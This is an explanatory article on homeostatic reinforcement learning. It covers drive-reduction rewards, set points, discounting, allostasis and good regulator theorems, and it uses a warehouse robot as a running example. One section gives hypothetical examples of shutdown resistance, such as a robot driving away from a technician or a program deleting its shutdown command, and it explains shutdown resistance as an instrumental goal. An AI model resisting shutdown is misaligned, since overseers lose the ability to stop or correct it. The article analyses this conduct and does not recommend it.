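# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and agents that model their own internal variables

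## Needs, set points and rewards

A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse drains its battery as it works. It has to charge often enough that it doesn't stop in an aisle, where somebody would have to fetch it, but not so often that parcels pile up. A fixed rule such as "charge at 20 percent" is enough for many robots, but it starts to fail when the routes get longer, when a cold building drains the battery faster, or when the motors must also stay below some temperature and the two needs conflict. The robot could instead learn by trial and error when to work and when to charge, if the signal it learns from reflects the state of its battery.

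Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts on its surroundings, learns from numerical rewards. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the agent's *internal variables*, which are quantities such as charge, temperature or stored energy that describe its own body or resources. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out the theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* as an account of how animals learn to meet their needs. Most of the theory's vocabulary is much older and comes from physiology and psychology.

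### Homeostasis and the thermostat

The nineteenth-century French physiologist Claude Bernard observed that an animal's tissues live in a fluid "internal environment", which birds and mammals keep steady when the weather changes. Cold air slows down a frog but not a dog, for example. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, point out that Bernard meant conditions good enough for the tissues to do their work, not literally constant ones. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* for this in the 1920s, choosing the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because the states vary. By his figures, human body temperature moves between 36.3 and 37.3 °C on a normal day. A person can survive a fall to 24 °C, though not be active at that temperature, and a lasting 42 to 43 °C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Homeostasis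 in this sense means keeping internal variables within the range in which the system can go on working.

In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, narrowed the idea to one mechanism, negative feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a target value, the *set point*. It turns the heating up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm, so the correction opposes the deviation whatever caused it, such as an open window or a crowd of guests. If one part were connected backwards, extra warmth would bring on more heating, and the temperature would keep rising.

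Physiologists carried the scheme over to the body. Harold Hammel's 1965 model of temperature control in mammals has the form

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

where R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ its basal rate, T_h the temperature of the hypothalamus (the brain region that Hammel took to be the controller) and T_set the set point. The constant α fixes the strength and direction of the response. The further the temperature strays from the set point, the harder the body works to bring it back.

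However, set points turned out to vary. Hammel's dogs had a set point of 38.8 °C when their surroundings were at 23 °C, and 41 °C when their surroundings were at 13.3 °C. Camels let their temperature rise to nearly 41 °C by day and fall as low as 34.2 °C the following night. Bechtel and Bich argue from such cases that negative feedback around a fixed value is only one way an organism maintains itself. A robot that holds its charge at exactly 70 percent and one that lets its charge vary between 20 and 100 percent are both homeostatic by Cannon's standard, but the first will spend far more of its day at the charger.

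### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat works because somebody has connected it the right way round. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what sort of machine could find the right connections for itself. He observed that every species has some variables that are closely tied to survival, and he called these its *essential variables*. Systolic blood pressure is one in humans, because a fall from 120 to 30 millimeters of mercury will soon kill a person, but hair length is not. Ashby defined survival as every essential variable staying within its limits, and adaptive behavior as behavior that keeps them there.

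Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to test his reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the positions of the magnets were the variables that had to stay within limits. The tilt of each magnet controlled an electric current that ran to the other three units and pushed on their magnets. Whether the magnets settled in the center or swung off to the side depended on the strength and direction of the connections between the units. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closed and a stepping switch replaced that unit's connections with new ones, whose values Ashby had taken from a printed table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, which made 390,625 combinations, and they kept stepping until the magnets returned to the center.

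In one test, Ashby reversed a connection on a single unit by hand. The magnet became unstable, and the first new setting stabilized it. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fiber so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fiber in place, and it became unstable again when he removed the fiber. Ashby observed that an ordinary automatic pilot with its ailerons connected in reverse would roll the aircraft further and further over. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would then change its connections until the aircraft leveled out.

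The homeostat's weakness was that it searched for stable settings at random. It treated a setting that almost stabilized the magnets the same as one that failed completely. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, blames this random search for homeostats' inability to scale to larger problems and replaces it with reinforcement learning.

### Hull's theory of reward

The American psychologist Clark Hull linked bodily needs to learning in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). For Hull, a need is a departure, through too little or too much, from the conditions of food, water, temperature and so on that are best for survival. The need gives rise to a *drive*, which energizes behavior in general. His law of primary reinforcement says that when an animal responds to a stimulus and a need diminishes immediately afterwards, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response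 in future. A hungry rat presses a lever, food arrives, hunger falls, and the rat presses more readily the next time. According to this theory, called *drive reduction*, an outcome is rewarding because it lowers drive. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, shows that Hull wavered in the book over whether the need itself had to diminish or the sensations that go with it, such as hunger pangs. The first view was difficult to defend because digestion takes time, so a meal relieves the need only well after the animal has eaten. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had chosen the sensations. Later experiments on animals damaged the theory, but homeostatic reinforcement learning keeps its central idea in a more exact form, with drive defined as a single number that measures how far the internal variables are from their set points.

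### Learning from reward

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which usually assigns a probability to every action in every state, and learning means improving the policy. For the warehouse robot, the state might include its position, load and charge. The battery counts as part of the environment here, even though it is inside the robot's casing. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explicitly places the body's dynamics in the environment with which the agent interacts.

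The agent tries to maximize the total of its future rewards, with later rewards weighing less:

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent slightly prefers the shorter route. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes discounting by γ as equivalent to assuming that everything has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

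In some tasks, the agent's run ends at a *terminal state*, after which the agent receives no more reward. A terminal state is the formal counterpart of death, although in many tasks it only marks the end of a game. Its value is exactly zero, so whether reaching it is a loss depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected.

This leaves open where the rewards come from. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) stresses that in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer specifies them in advance. For the warehouse robot, a designer might choose 1 point for a parcel and minus 10 for a flat battery, and the ratio between them would largely determine how cautious the robot became. Nobody chooses these numbers for an animal. According to Keramati and Gutkin, models of homeostasis implied that a hungry animal should eat but didn't explain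 how it learns to find food, while models of reinforcement learning could explain this learning but assumed that food is rewarding.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning computes reward from the body's internal state. An outcome earns a positive reward if it lowers the drive and a negative one if it raises it. The same meal is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfed one, without a separate rule for each case.

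When a machine is rewarded for keeping its internal variables near their set points, the designer still has to choose which variables count, where their set points lie and how heavily to weight each one. A robot rewarded only for keeping its battery healthy has no reason to carry parcels, and its best policy may be to sit on the charger. To get parcels delivered, the designer has to add a reward for deliveries or make deliveries the way to get charge.

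### What an internal variable can do

Papers on agents with "needs" or "internal states" often describe quite different systems, because an agent's design can use an internal variable in four ways.

| Role of the variable | What the designer does | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent observes it | Includes it in the state | The policy receives the battery reading |
| The agent is rewarded for it | Computes the reward from it | Charge that moves toward the set point earns points |
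| It ends the run | Makes leaving the range a terminal state | A flat battery stops the run for good |
| The agent predicts it | Trains a model to forecast it | The model estimates the charge left after the next trip |

A single variable can have all of these roles at once or only one of them, and behavior alone may not reveal which. For example, suppose a robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, but its run ends when the battery is flat. It will probably learn to charge, since a stopped robot delivers nothing, and an observer could not tell it from a robot with a homeostatic reward for keeping its battery charged. The difference would appear if the parcels ran out for good, because the robot with the homeostatic reward would keep charging, while the other would gain nothing by it.

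An agent can observe or predict an internal variable without regulating it. A policy can receive a battery reading that has no effect on its actions, and a model can forecast the charge to within a percent while no action depends on the forecast. If an agent is instead rewarded for charge but has no battery reading, plugging in sometimes earns points and sometimes loses them, and the agent cannot tell these occasions apart.

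### Three meanings of self-preservation

Ashby wrote that the kind of system he described would be "self-preserving through active and complex behaviour". He meant that it would keep its variables within limits, which is called *regulation*. Thermostats and robots that keep their charge between 40 and 80 percent both regulate in this sense.

*Termination avoidance* is acting to avoid reaching a terminal state. For example, Yoshida restated the homeostat's aim as maximizing the probability of surviving many steps, and his simulated agents learned to eat food and avoid poison.

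An agent shows *shutdown resistance* when it acts to stop people from switching it off. For example, a warehouse robot might drive away whenever a technician reaches for its switch, or a program might delete the command that is about to close it.

Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. Ashby's homeostat regulated well. When he pushed its magnets aside and reversed its connections, it brought the magnets back. But it responded to the positions of the magnets, regardless of who or what had moved them, and it had no way to stop him from unplugging it. Regulation can even favor shutdown, since a robot rewarded for having cool motors may get closer to its set point if a shutdown cools them.

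A robot that has learned to avoid a flat battery may or may not resist a technician who tries to switch it off. Its battery may have run flat thousands of times in training without anyone ever trying to switch it off. Whether the habit carries over depends on how the training treated shutdown and on whether the robot can influence what the technician does, and only a test that includes a switch can settle it. Shutdown resistance also doesn't require internal variables. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels could block the switch because it can't deliver any while it is off. Staying on would then be an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and the robot's behavior would not be evidence about the effects of a homeostatic reward.

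## How a reward is computed from internal needs

To learn from its needs, an agent has to combine several internal variables, such as battery charge and motor temperature, into one reward. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin proposed doing this with a measure of distance. The body's state is a point in a space with one axis for each variable, the set points define another point in that space, and the drive is the distance between the two points. They developed the theory more fully in 2014.

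### Drive and reward

Let H stand for the current values h₁, h₂, …, h_N of the internal variables, and H* for their set points. The drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Each variable contributes the absolute difference between its value and its set point, raised to the power n. The drive is the m-th root of the sum of these contributions. It is zero when every variable is at its set point and positive otherwise. Both n and m are free parameters.

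An outcome K changes the variables by k₁, k₂ and so on. A meal might add 2 units of energy and no water, for example. The body moves from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Because digestion is slow, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates K from taste.

If n = 4, m = 2, and energy is the only variable away from its set point, the drive is the energy deficit squared. An agent with a deficit of 4 units has a drive of 16. A meal of 2 units reduces the deficit to 2 and the drive to 4, so the agent receives a reward of 12. A second such meal removes the remaining deficit and gives a reward of 4. A third takes the agent 2 units past its set point, which raises the drive back to 4, so the reward is −4.

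Now suppose the agent also starts with a water deficit of 4. The drive is √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and the first meal lowers it to √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.5. That meal now gives a reward of about 6.1 instead of 12. A second meal would give about 0.5, while a drink of 2 units would give about 10.8, so an agent that always chose the larger reward would switch to water.

### What the exponents do

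Keramati and Gutkin wanted the drive to reproduce four patterns in animal behavior, and the example shows all four. Larger outcomes give more reward, up to the set point. From an energy deficit of 4 and no thirst, meals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units give rewards of 7, 12, 15 and 16. Deprivation increases the reward for the same meal (12 instead of 4), and an unrelated need reduces it (6.1 instead of 12). The fourth pattern is risk aversion, which arises because each extra unit of food adds less reward than the one before. A certain meal of 2 gives a reward of 12, while a coin toss between a meal of 4 and nothing gives an average of 8 for the same expected amount of food.

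All four patterns appear when n > m > 1. The table gives the reward for a meal of 2 units under three choices of the exponents.

| State before the meal | n = 4, m = 2 | n = 2, m = 1 | n = 2, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy deficit of 4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Energy deficit of 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| No deficit | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Energy deficit of 4, water deficit of 4 | 6.1 | 12 | 1.2 |

With n = m = 2, the drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If energy is the only need, the reward for the meal is then 2 whether the agent is starving or nearly full. When n is larger than m, the drive rises more steeply as the deficit grows, so reducing a large deficit earns more than reducing a small one by the same amount. With m = 1 there is no root, so the drive is a sum with one term for each need, and thirst has no effect on the value of food.

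The root also has the drawback that a robot with one badly neglected variable would get little reward or punishment for what it did to the others until it had dealt with the first. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, a meal of 2 gives a reward of −4 to an agent with no deficits, but only about −0.5 to one with no energy deficit and a water deficit of 4.

Published versions of the formula are inconsistent. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin wrote that m = n = 1 gives Euclidean distance, but it gives the sum of the gaps. In 2011 they had correctly given m = n = 2, but they printed the condition for the four patterns as m > n > 2, with m and n swapped. If m were larger than n, a meal would be worth more to a nearly full agent than to a starving one. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues use m for the inner exponent and n for the root, so their condition m > n > 1 is the same as n > m > 1 in the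 notation above.

Adding a bonus to the reward changes the internal level at which the agent settles. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin gave very tasty food an extra reward T in addition to the fall in drive. When the drive is the deficit squared, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of a meal. With a bonus of 4 and meals of 2 units, the agent regulates its energy as if the set point were 1 unit higher. A designer who gave the warehouse robot extra points each time it plugged in could expect it to overcharge for the same reason.

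### Earlier rewards that depend on need

Before 2011, most models that tied reward to need multiplied an outcome's usual value by a factor that rose with deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that their own formula, which defines reward as the reduction in drive, reduces to this when outcomes are small, because a small step changes the drive by roughly the size of the step times the slope of the drive. If the drive is the deficit squared, an outcome of size K has an exact reward of 2 × deficit × K − K², and the multiplicative approximation leaves out the K² term. That term is negligible for a very small meal but becomes large as meals get bigger. With a deficit of 4, a meal of size 10 has a reward of 80 under multiplication and −20 under drive reduction. An experiment could distinguish the two, since reward keeps rising with meal size under multiplication but rises and then falls under drive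 reduction.

Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, gave a robot a set of drives whose priorities adapted during its lifetime. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe the reward in that system as a weighted sum of drives, each ranging from 0 (total dissatisfaction) to 1 (total satiation), with weights that favored resources that were hard to reach. Laurencon and colleagues left such weights out of their own model because an agent that explores its surroundings learns for itself which resources are scarce.

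*Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, defines reward as the progress an agent makes toward its comfort zone, divided by the size of the drives that remain afterward, with a further factor for how scarce resources are. Leaving scarcity aside, a meal of 1 gives a reward of 1/3 when it cuts a deficit from 4 to 3, and 1 when it cuts a deficit from 2 to 1. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with n = 4 and m = 2, gives 7 and 3, so it ranks the two meals in the opposite order. The simulated agent in *Hedonic Value* still learned to regulate itself, so an agent can evidently learn regulation with either ranking. In a world where every object could serve every need, it eventually chose the behavior that matched its most urgent drive 72 percent of the time, although it made a fifth of its choices at random.

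The scheme closest to Ashby's punishes an agent only when its internal state leaves a permitted zone. Keramati and Gutkin credit it to Hugues Bersini, who used it in 1994. Such an agent has no reason to prefer the middle of the zone to the edge, except to reduce the risk of leaving the zone.

### Why maximizing reward minimizes drive

Keramati and Gutkin's main theoretical result, which can be proved with algebra alone, is that an agent that maximizes its discounted reward also minimizes its discounted drive.

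Suppose a run lasts w steps. Call the drive at the start D₀, the drive after the first step D₁, and so on up to D_w. The sum of discounted drives is

SDD = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … + γ^(w−1)D_w

The reward at each step is the fall in drive, so the sum of discounted rewards is

SDR = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γ^(w−1)(D_(w−1) − D_w)

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. D₁ appears with a minus sign at the end of the first step, and again with a plus sign and a weight of γ at the start of the second, which leaves −(1−γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ leaves −γ(1−γ)D₂. If the run ends at the set point, D_w is zero, and collecting the terms gives

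SDR = D₀ − (1−γ)·SDD

The agent can't change its starting value, D₀, and 1−γ is positive when γ is below 1. Minimizing SDD therefore maximizes SDR.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts with an energy deficit of 4, so D₀ = 16. On a direct path, the deficit falls to 2 and then to 0. The rewards are 12 and 4, and their discounted sum is 15.6. The discounted drive along this path is 4, and 16 − 0.1 × 4 is also 15.6. On a detour, the deficit first grows to 6, then falls to 2 and 0. The rewards are −20, 32 and 4, and their discounted sum is 12.04. The discounted drive is 39.6, nearly ten times as high as on the direct path.

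It's easy to miss that the proof compares only paths that end at the set point. For a path that ends anywhere else, the same algebra leaves an extra term:

SDR = D₀ − (1−γ)·SDD − γ^w·D_w

The drive remaining at the end now also reduces the agent's total reward, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose an agent with an energy deficit of 4 has two steps left. It could eat enough to bring the deficit to 0 and then return to a deficit of 2, or it could cut the deficit to 2 and then to 1. The first path has the lower discounted drive (3.6 versus 4.9), but the second earns more reward (14.7 versus 12.4).

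The extra term does not affect the equivalence in two cases. Among paths of equal length that end in the same state, the term is the same for every path. In a very long run, γ^w shrinks toward zero, and so does the term if the drive stays bounded. The term matters when runs can stop at different times, as they do if the agent can die.

Yoshida and colleagues connect the result to *reward shaping*, a technique that speeds up learning by rewarding an agent for progress along the way. The connection becomes visible when the reward for one step is split in two:

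D_t − D_(t+1) = (D_t − γD_(t+1)) − (1−γ)D_(t+1)

Over an endless run, the discounted sum of the first part is D₀ whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best. But it lets the agent find out immediately whether a step helped. The second part is a small penalty at every step for having any drive, which makes regulation the best policy.

### Why the agent has to discount

If γ = 1, the factor 1−γ is zero, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, regardless of the drive in between. The direct path in the example then earns 12 + 4 = 16, and the detour earns −20 + 32 + 4 = 16. A path on which the deficit grew to 100 before it closed would also earn 16, if the body survived.

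Keramati and Gutkin explain this with a hill walk. A walker has one hour to get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point and wants to minimize the sum of the heights along the route. Height stands for drive, so steps downhill add reward and steps uphill subtract it. If early heights count for more than later ones, the best plan is to go straight down, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb back at the end. They add that if all heights count equally, the summed height depends only on the two end points.

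This last step is a mistake. An hour spent mostly at the bottom adds up to less height than an hour on the ridge, however the walker weights the minutes. Only the summed reward depends solely on the end points, because every meter down cancels a meter up. Without discounting, a walker who collects points for descending therefore has no reason to go down, although a walker who wants to be low still does.

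Preparing for a future need also depends on discounting. Keramati and Gutkin considered an animal at its normal temperature that notices a sign of coming cold. It can shiver now to warm up in advance. One step later the cold lowers its temperature, which returns to normal a step after that. If the drop is 2 degrees, the drive is the squared deviation from normal, and γ = 0.9, an animal that does nothing gets a total discounted reward of −0.36. If it warms up by 1 degree in advance, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, for a total of −0.19. Warming up by 2 degrees gives −0.40. The best response is to warm up by about half of the drop. With γ = 1, all three totals are zero, and the animal gains nothing by preparing.

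In the first version of their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin argued that animals discount the future because discounting rules out dangerous detours. One reviewer called the argument bizarre, objecting that a body that reaches 45 °C never returns to 37 °C, so no such detour is available to rule out. The reviewer thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin replied that their point was mathematical and withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

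The reviewer also suspected that the problem arises only within the theory's own formalism, and this seems right. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, an agent in a run of fixed length would stay near its set point even with γ = 1. Keramati and Gutkin need discounting because they reward *changes* in drive, and without discounting, successive changes cancel when they are summed.

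### A body that changes by itself

In the original theory, the internal variables do not change when the agent does nothing. Laurencon and colleagues point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. The discount factor also applies once per action, so a delay of an hour and a delay of a second discount a reward equally if each spans one action.

Their version runs in continuous time, and the body drifts away from its set point unless the agent does something about it. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling, r(t) = −dD/dt. Let V be the discounted reward over the whole future and J the discounted drive over the same period. Integration by parts then gives

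V = D + ln(γ)·J

where D is the current drive. This is the earlier equation in another form. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the policy with the largest V is the one with the smallest J. For γ = 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 that multiplies SDD in the step-by-step version.

These integrals extend over an infinite future, so the path doesn't have to end at the set point. Laurencon and colleagues instead have to assume that the internal variables stay within bounds, and the agent in their equation never dies. The older proof still works with drift because it uses only the sequence of drives, whatever caused them to change. But drift makes the problem more realistic, since a warehouse robot starts losing charge as soon as it finishes charging.

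### Learning when the reward keeps changing

When reward depends on the body, the reward for the same action can change as the body's state changes, which makes learning harder. The simplest solution is to treat every combination of internal and external state as a separate situation. Keramati and Gutkin note that this guarantees the best policy in theory but makes learning nearly impossible in practice, because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. For example, 10 levels of energy, 10 levels of water and 100 locations produce 10,000 combinations.

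An agent that has learned which outcome follows from which action can avoid much of this. When its needs change, it uses the formula to recalculate the value of each outcome from its new internal state. An agent that has stored only the values of its actions, not their outcomes, can't do this. For such an agent, Keramati and Gutkin suggest multiplying all the stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one, so that a hungrier animal does everything it has learned more vigorously.

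They say the shortcut works only when all the needs grow in proportion. Suppose the agent learned with deficits of 2 in both energy and water, and its energy deficit then rises to 4. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive almost triples, so the shortcut would almost triple the stored value of drinking. But the real reward for a drink of 2 units falls from 1.7 to 0.5, because hunger now competes with thirst.

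If the agent knows how its body and surroundings behave, it doesn't need trial and error. Yoshida and colleagues observe that the task then becomes a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions to minimize a cost. The problem is unusual because the cost depends only on the inside of the body, while most actions affect the outside. For example, a robot can't raise its charge directly and has to drive to a charger.

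### Is the result self-evident?

The journal eLife rejected the 2014 paper at first, accepted it after an appeal, and published the reviews. One reviewer, evidently the neuroscientist Karl Friston, identified himself as the author of the free energy principle, which holds that organisms act to avoid states that would be improbable for them. He called the paper scholarly and useful, but found the idea that optimal control applies to homeostasis "a little self-evident". He thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control. He also objected to the free parameters n, m and γ, because they make behavior "optimal" only relative to the values the authors choose.

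Keramati and Gutkin agreed that their theory and Friston's were closely connected and added a comparison to the paper, in which they also propose that drive can be read as Friston's "surprise". They argue that the theories apply at different levels, with Friston's describing what the organism computes, without needing a concept of reward, and theirs describing a procedure it could use. In that procedure, the body returns to its set point only through rewards, which lets them draw on what psychologists already know about conditioning. They also suggest that evolution sets the parameters n, m and the set points. Their response is a reasonable defense of reinforcement learning as a modeling choice, but it leaves Friston's deeper question open.

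The other reviewers disagreed about how much the proof achieves. In the second round, one called the link between homeostasis and discounted reward "important and non-trivial". Another pointed out that Keramati and Gutkin had built the conclusion into their definition of drive, and that the proof holds only within the theory, which doesn't cover sexual rewards, for example. The authors responded by adding "Within this framework" to the abstract.

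Friston has a point about the algebra, because the proof doesn't depend on the exponents and would work for any drive function, including one that describes no animal. This generality is convenient for building agents, since any reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the reward will also regulate the chosen variables, provided that it discounts future rewards and that the runs are long or end at the set point. Whether the theory holds for animals depends on the shape of the drive. If n > m > 1, thirst should make food less rewarding, and a meal that goes far enough past the set point should be punishing.

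## What predicting the internal state adds

An agent can learn from a homeostatic reward without forecasting its internal variables. If it has stored how much reward each action tends to bring at each level of charge, it only has to check its current charge and pick the action with the highest value. This works well as long as the body responds quickly to the agent's actions.

Reacting only to the current reading works less well when there is a delay. Suppose one of the warehouse robot's motors heats up by 3 °C per step while it runs, keeps heating at the same rate for two steps after the command to stop, and must not exceed 80 °C. A controller that waits until 78 °C, close to the limit, to give the command lets the motor reach 84 °C. A controller with a model of the motor adds the 6 degrees still to come to the current reading, so it gives the command at 74 °C and the motor peaks at 80 °C.

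A designer could get the same result by lowering the fixed threshold to 74 °C, but then the designer, not the controller, would have made the prediction, and for only one rate of heating. Under a heavier load that heats the motor by 5 degrees per step, the motor would reach 84 °C again with the lower threshold. A controller whose model includes the load gives the command at 70 °C. Trial and error could also find a threshold for each load, but would involve some overheating with each new one.

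Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define a world model by two components: the hidden states that matter to the agent, and a transition model that predicts how those states change, both on their own and in response to actions. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, writes the transition model for internal variables as

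v(t+1) = f(v(t), a(t), s(t)) + ε(t)

where v stands for the internal variables, a for the action, s for the state of the surroundings and ε for variation that the model can't predict. For the motor, v has to include more than the temperature. A motor running at 78 °C will peak at 84 °C if it gets the command now, but one that got the command a step ago will peak at 81 °C.

Candia-Rivera uses *interoception*, the sensing of one's own internal variables, only for readings that influence what the agent does. He calls readings that influence nothing passive telemetry, and a forecast that no action depends on is also telemetry.

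### Allostasis

*Allostasis* is regulation that acts on a predicted need before the need arises. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988. Stephan and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, give the example of strong sunlight, which warms the body at once and dehydrates it later. An animal that can predict both effects can act before it is short of water. Allostasis can also move a variable away from its usual set point for a while. For example, an animal that expects to meet an enemy may raise its heart rate and hormone levels in advance, though the same changes would normally be a disturbance.

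Stephan and colleagues favor an account in which the prediction shifts the set point and ordinary feedback then moves the body toward it. If a prediction of cold weather raises the set point from 37 to 38 °C, a body at 37 °C is now too cold and starts to shiver. This account fits Hammel's finding that dogs had a higher set point in colder surroundings.

Keramati and Gutkin explain anticipation with a fixed set point, because the animal in their model earns more total discounted reward by shivering before the cold arrives. They see this as an advantage over allostasis, which they think allows only reflexive anticipation, whereas their agents could also learn to press a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming. This seems too narrow a reading of allostasis, because Stephan and colleagues explicitly include behavior. In practice, an agent that shifts its set point needs a rule for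 how far to shift it, while one that learns from reward has to go through the cold several times.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Keramati and Gutkin also argued that an animal that regulates its body must learn a model of its environment, "either explicit or implicit". They based this on Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

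Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state, and an output that depends on both. For a thermostat that measures the weather, the system is the outside temperature, the response is the heater setting, and the output is the room temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it keeps the entropy of the output low, which means the output takes few values and is easy to predict. They proved that a regulator that is as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary always gives the same response to the same state of the system. They called this mapping from states to responses a model. A thermostat that runs the heater at 2 kilowatts whenever it is 5 °C outside, and at 1 kilowatt whenever it is 12 °C, is a model of the weather in their sense.

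The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called it "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Modelling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from partial information, and the theorem doesn't require a regulator to do this. The thermostat doesn't need to reconstruct the outside temperature because it measures it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof doesn't cover every good regulator. If two heater settings had the same effect on the room, a thermostat that chose between them at random would regulate just as well, but the theorem wouldn't cover it because it would be needlessly complicated. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee health, since a room held at a steady 45 °C is perfectly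 predictable but too hot to be healthy.

Several people have tried to prove something closer to what the original paper's title claims. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. Wentworth adds an information bottleneck, in which the regulator must compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns what it will need them for. The best use of that memory is then to store a model in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that doesn't yet know its deliveries for the day does best to remember its charge and how fast it is draining, whereas a robot that makes the same delivery every day needs to remember only whether to charge first.

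Virgo and colleagues changed the definition of a model instead. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment have a set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once inside. For any internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states that can occur with it in this set and treat the list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new sensor input. However, the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation, and it can be trivial. A robot that never leaves a reliable charger keeps its charge in range whatever happens in the rest of the warehouse, so the belief an observer could attribute to it rules nothing out.

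The model in their paper is always a model of the environment, even when the agent is regulating its own body. Neither theorem therefore shows that a robot that keeps its charge in range can forecast that charge. The surest way to give a robot that ability is to build it in.

### Training a model of the body

The simplest method is to log the robot's internal readings, actions and surroundings, and train a network to predict the next internal readings from them. Before acting, the robot runs several plans through the network, computes the drive at each predicted step and chooses the plan with the highest homeostatic reward. Because the network predicts charge and temperature instead of reward, the designer can change a set point without retraining the network.

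The robot also has parcels to deliver. Candia-Rivera combines the two aims by subtracting a cost from the task reward:

r = r_task − λ·c

where c grows as the internal variables leave their preferred ranges and λ sets how much this matters. He suggests that the subtraction may keep success at the task from compensating for severe internal instability. But a weighted sum permits exactly that trade. With λ = 1, a plan that earns 60 points for deliveries and costs 50 for an overheated motor comes out 10 points ahead of doing nothing. Only a hard limit, or a penalty larger than any possible task reward, rules it out.

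Candia-Rivera's framework also lets the internal variables control how much the agent explores. A robot with a low battery could become more cautious and head for the charger it knows, or explore more to look for a nearer one. He cites biological precedents for both and leaves the choice to the designer. A model of the battery would help here by predicting whether the robot can reach the known charger.

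### Ringstrom's agent without rewards

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) avoids the trade-off between parcels and motors by doing without a reward. Its "self-preserving agent" plans over a simulated physiology in which it can get trapped in a state it can never leave. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) develops the approach further. In its main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find the key to a mountain door on the way, and drink from a lake often enough to stay alive. The badger's position, hydration and finished errands are modeled separately, and another function connects the models so that drinking at the lake raises hydration. Keeping the models separate spares the agent much of the work of planning over every combination of position, hydration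 and finished errands.

For each goal, the agent computes the highest probability κ of reaching it from state x without violating a constraint, such as a minimum level of hydration:

κ(x) = max over a of [ f_g·f_c + (1 − f_g)·f_c·Σ P(x′|x,a)·κ(x′) ]

f_g is the probability that action a achieves the goal immediately, f_c is the probability that it violates no constraint, and P(x′|x,a) is the probability that it leads to state x′. The first term covers success at this step, and the second covers the case where the agent continues because it has neither succeeded nor failed.

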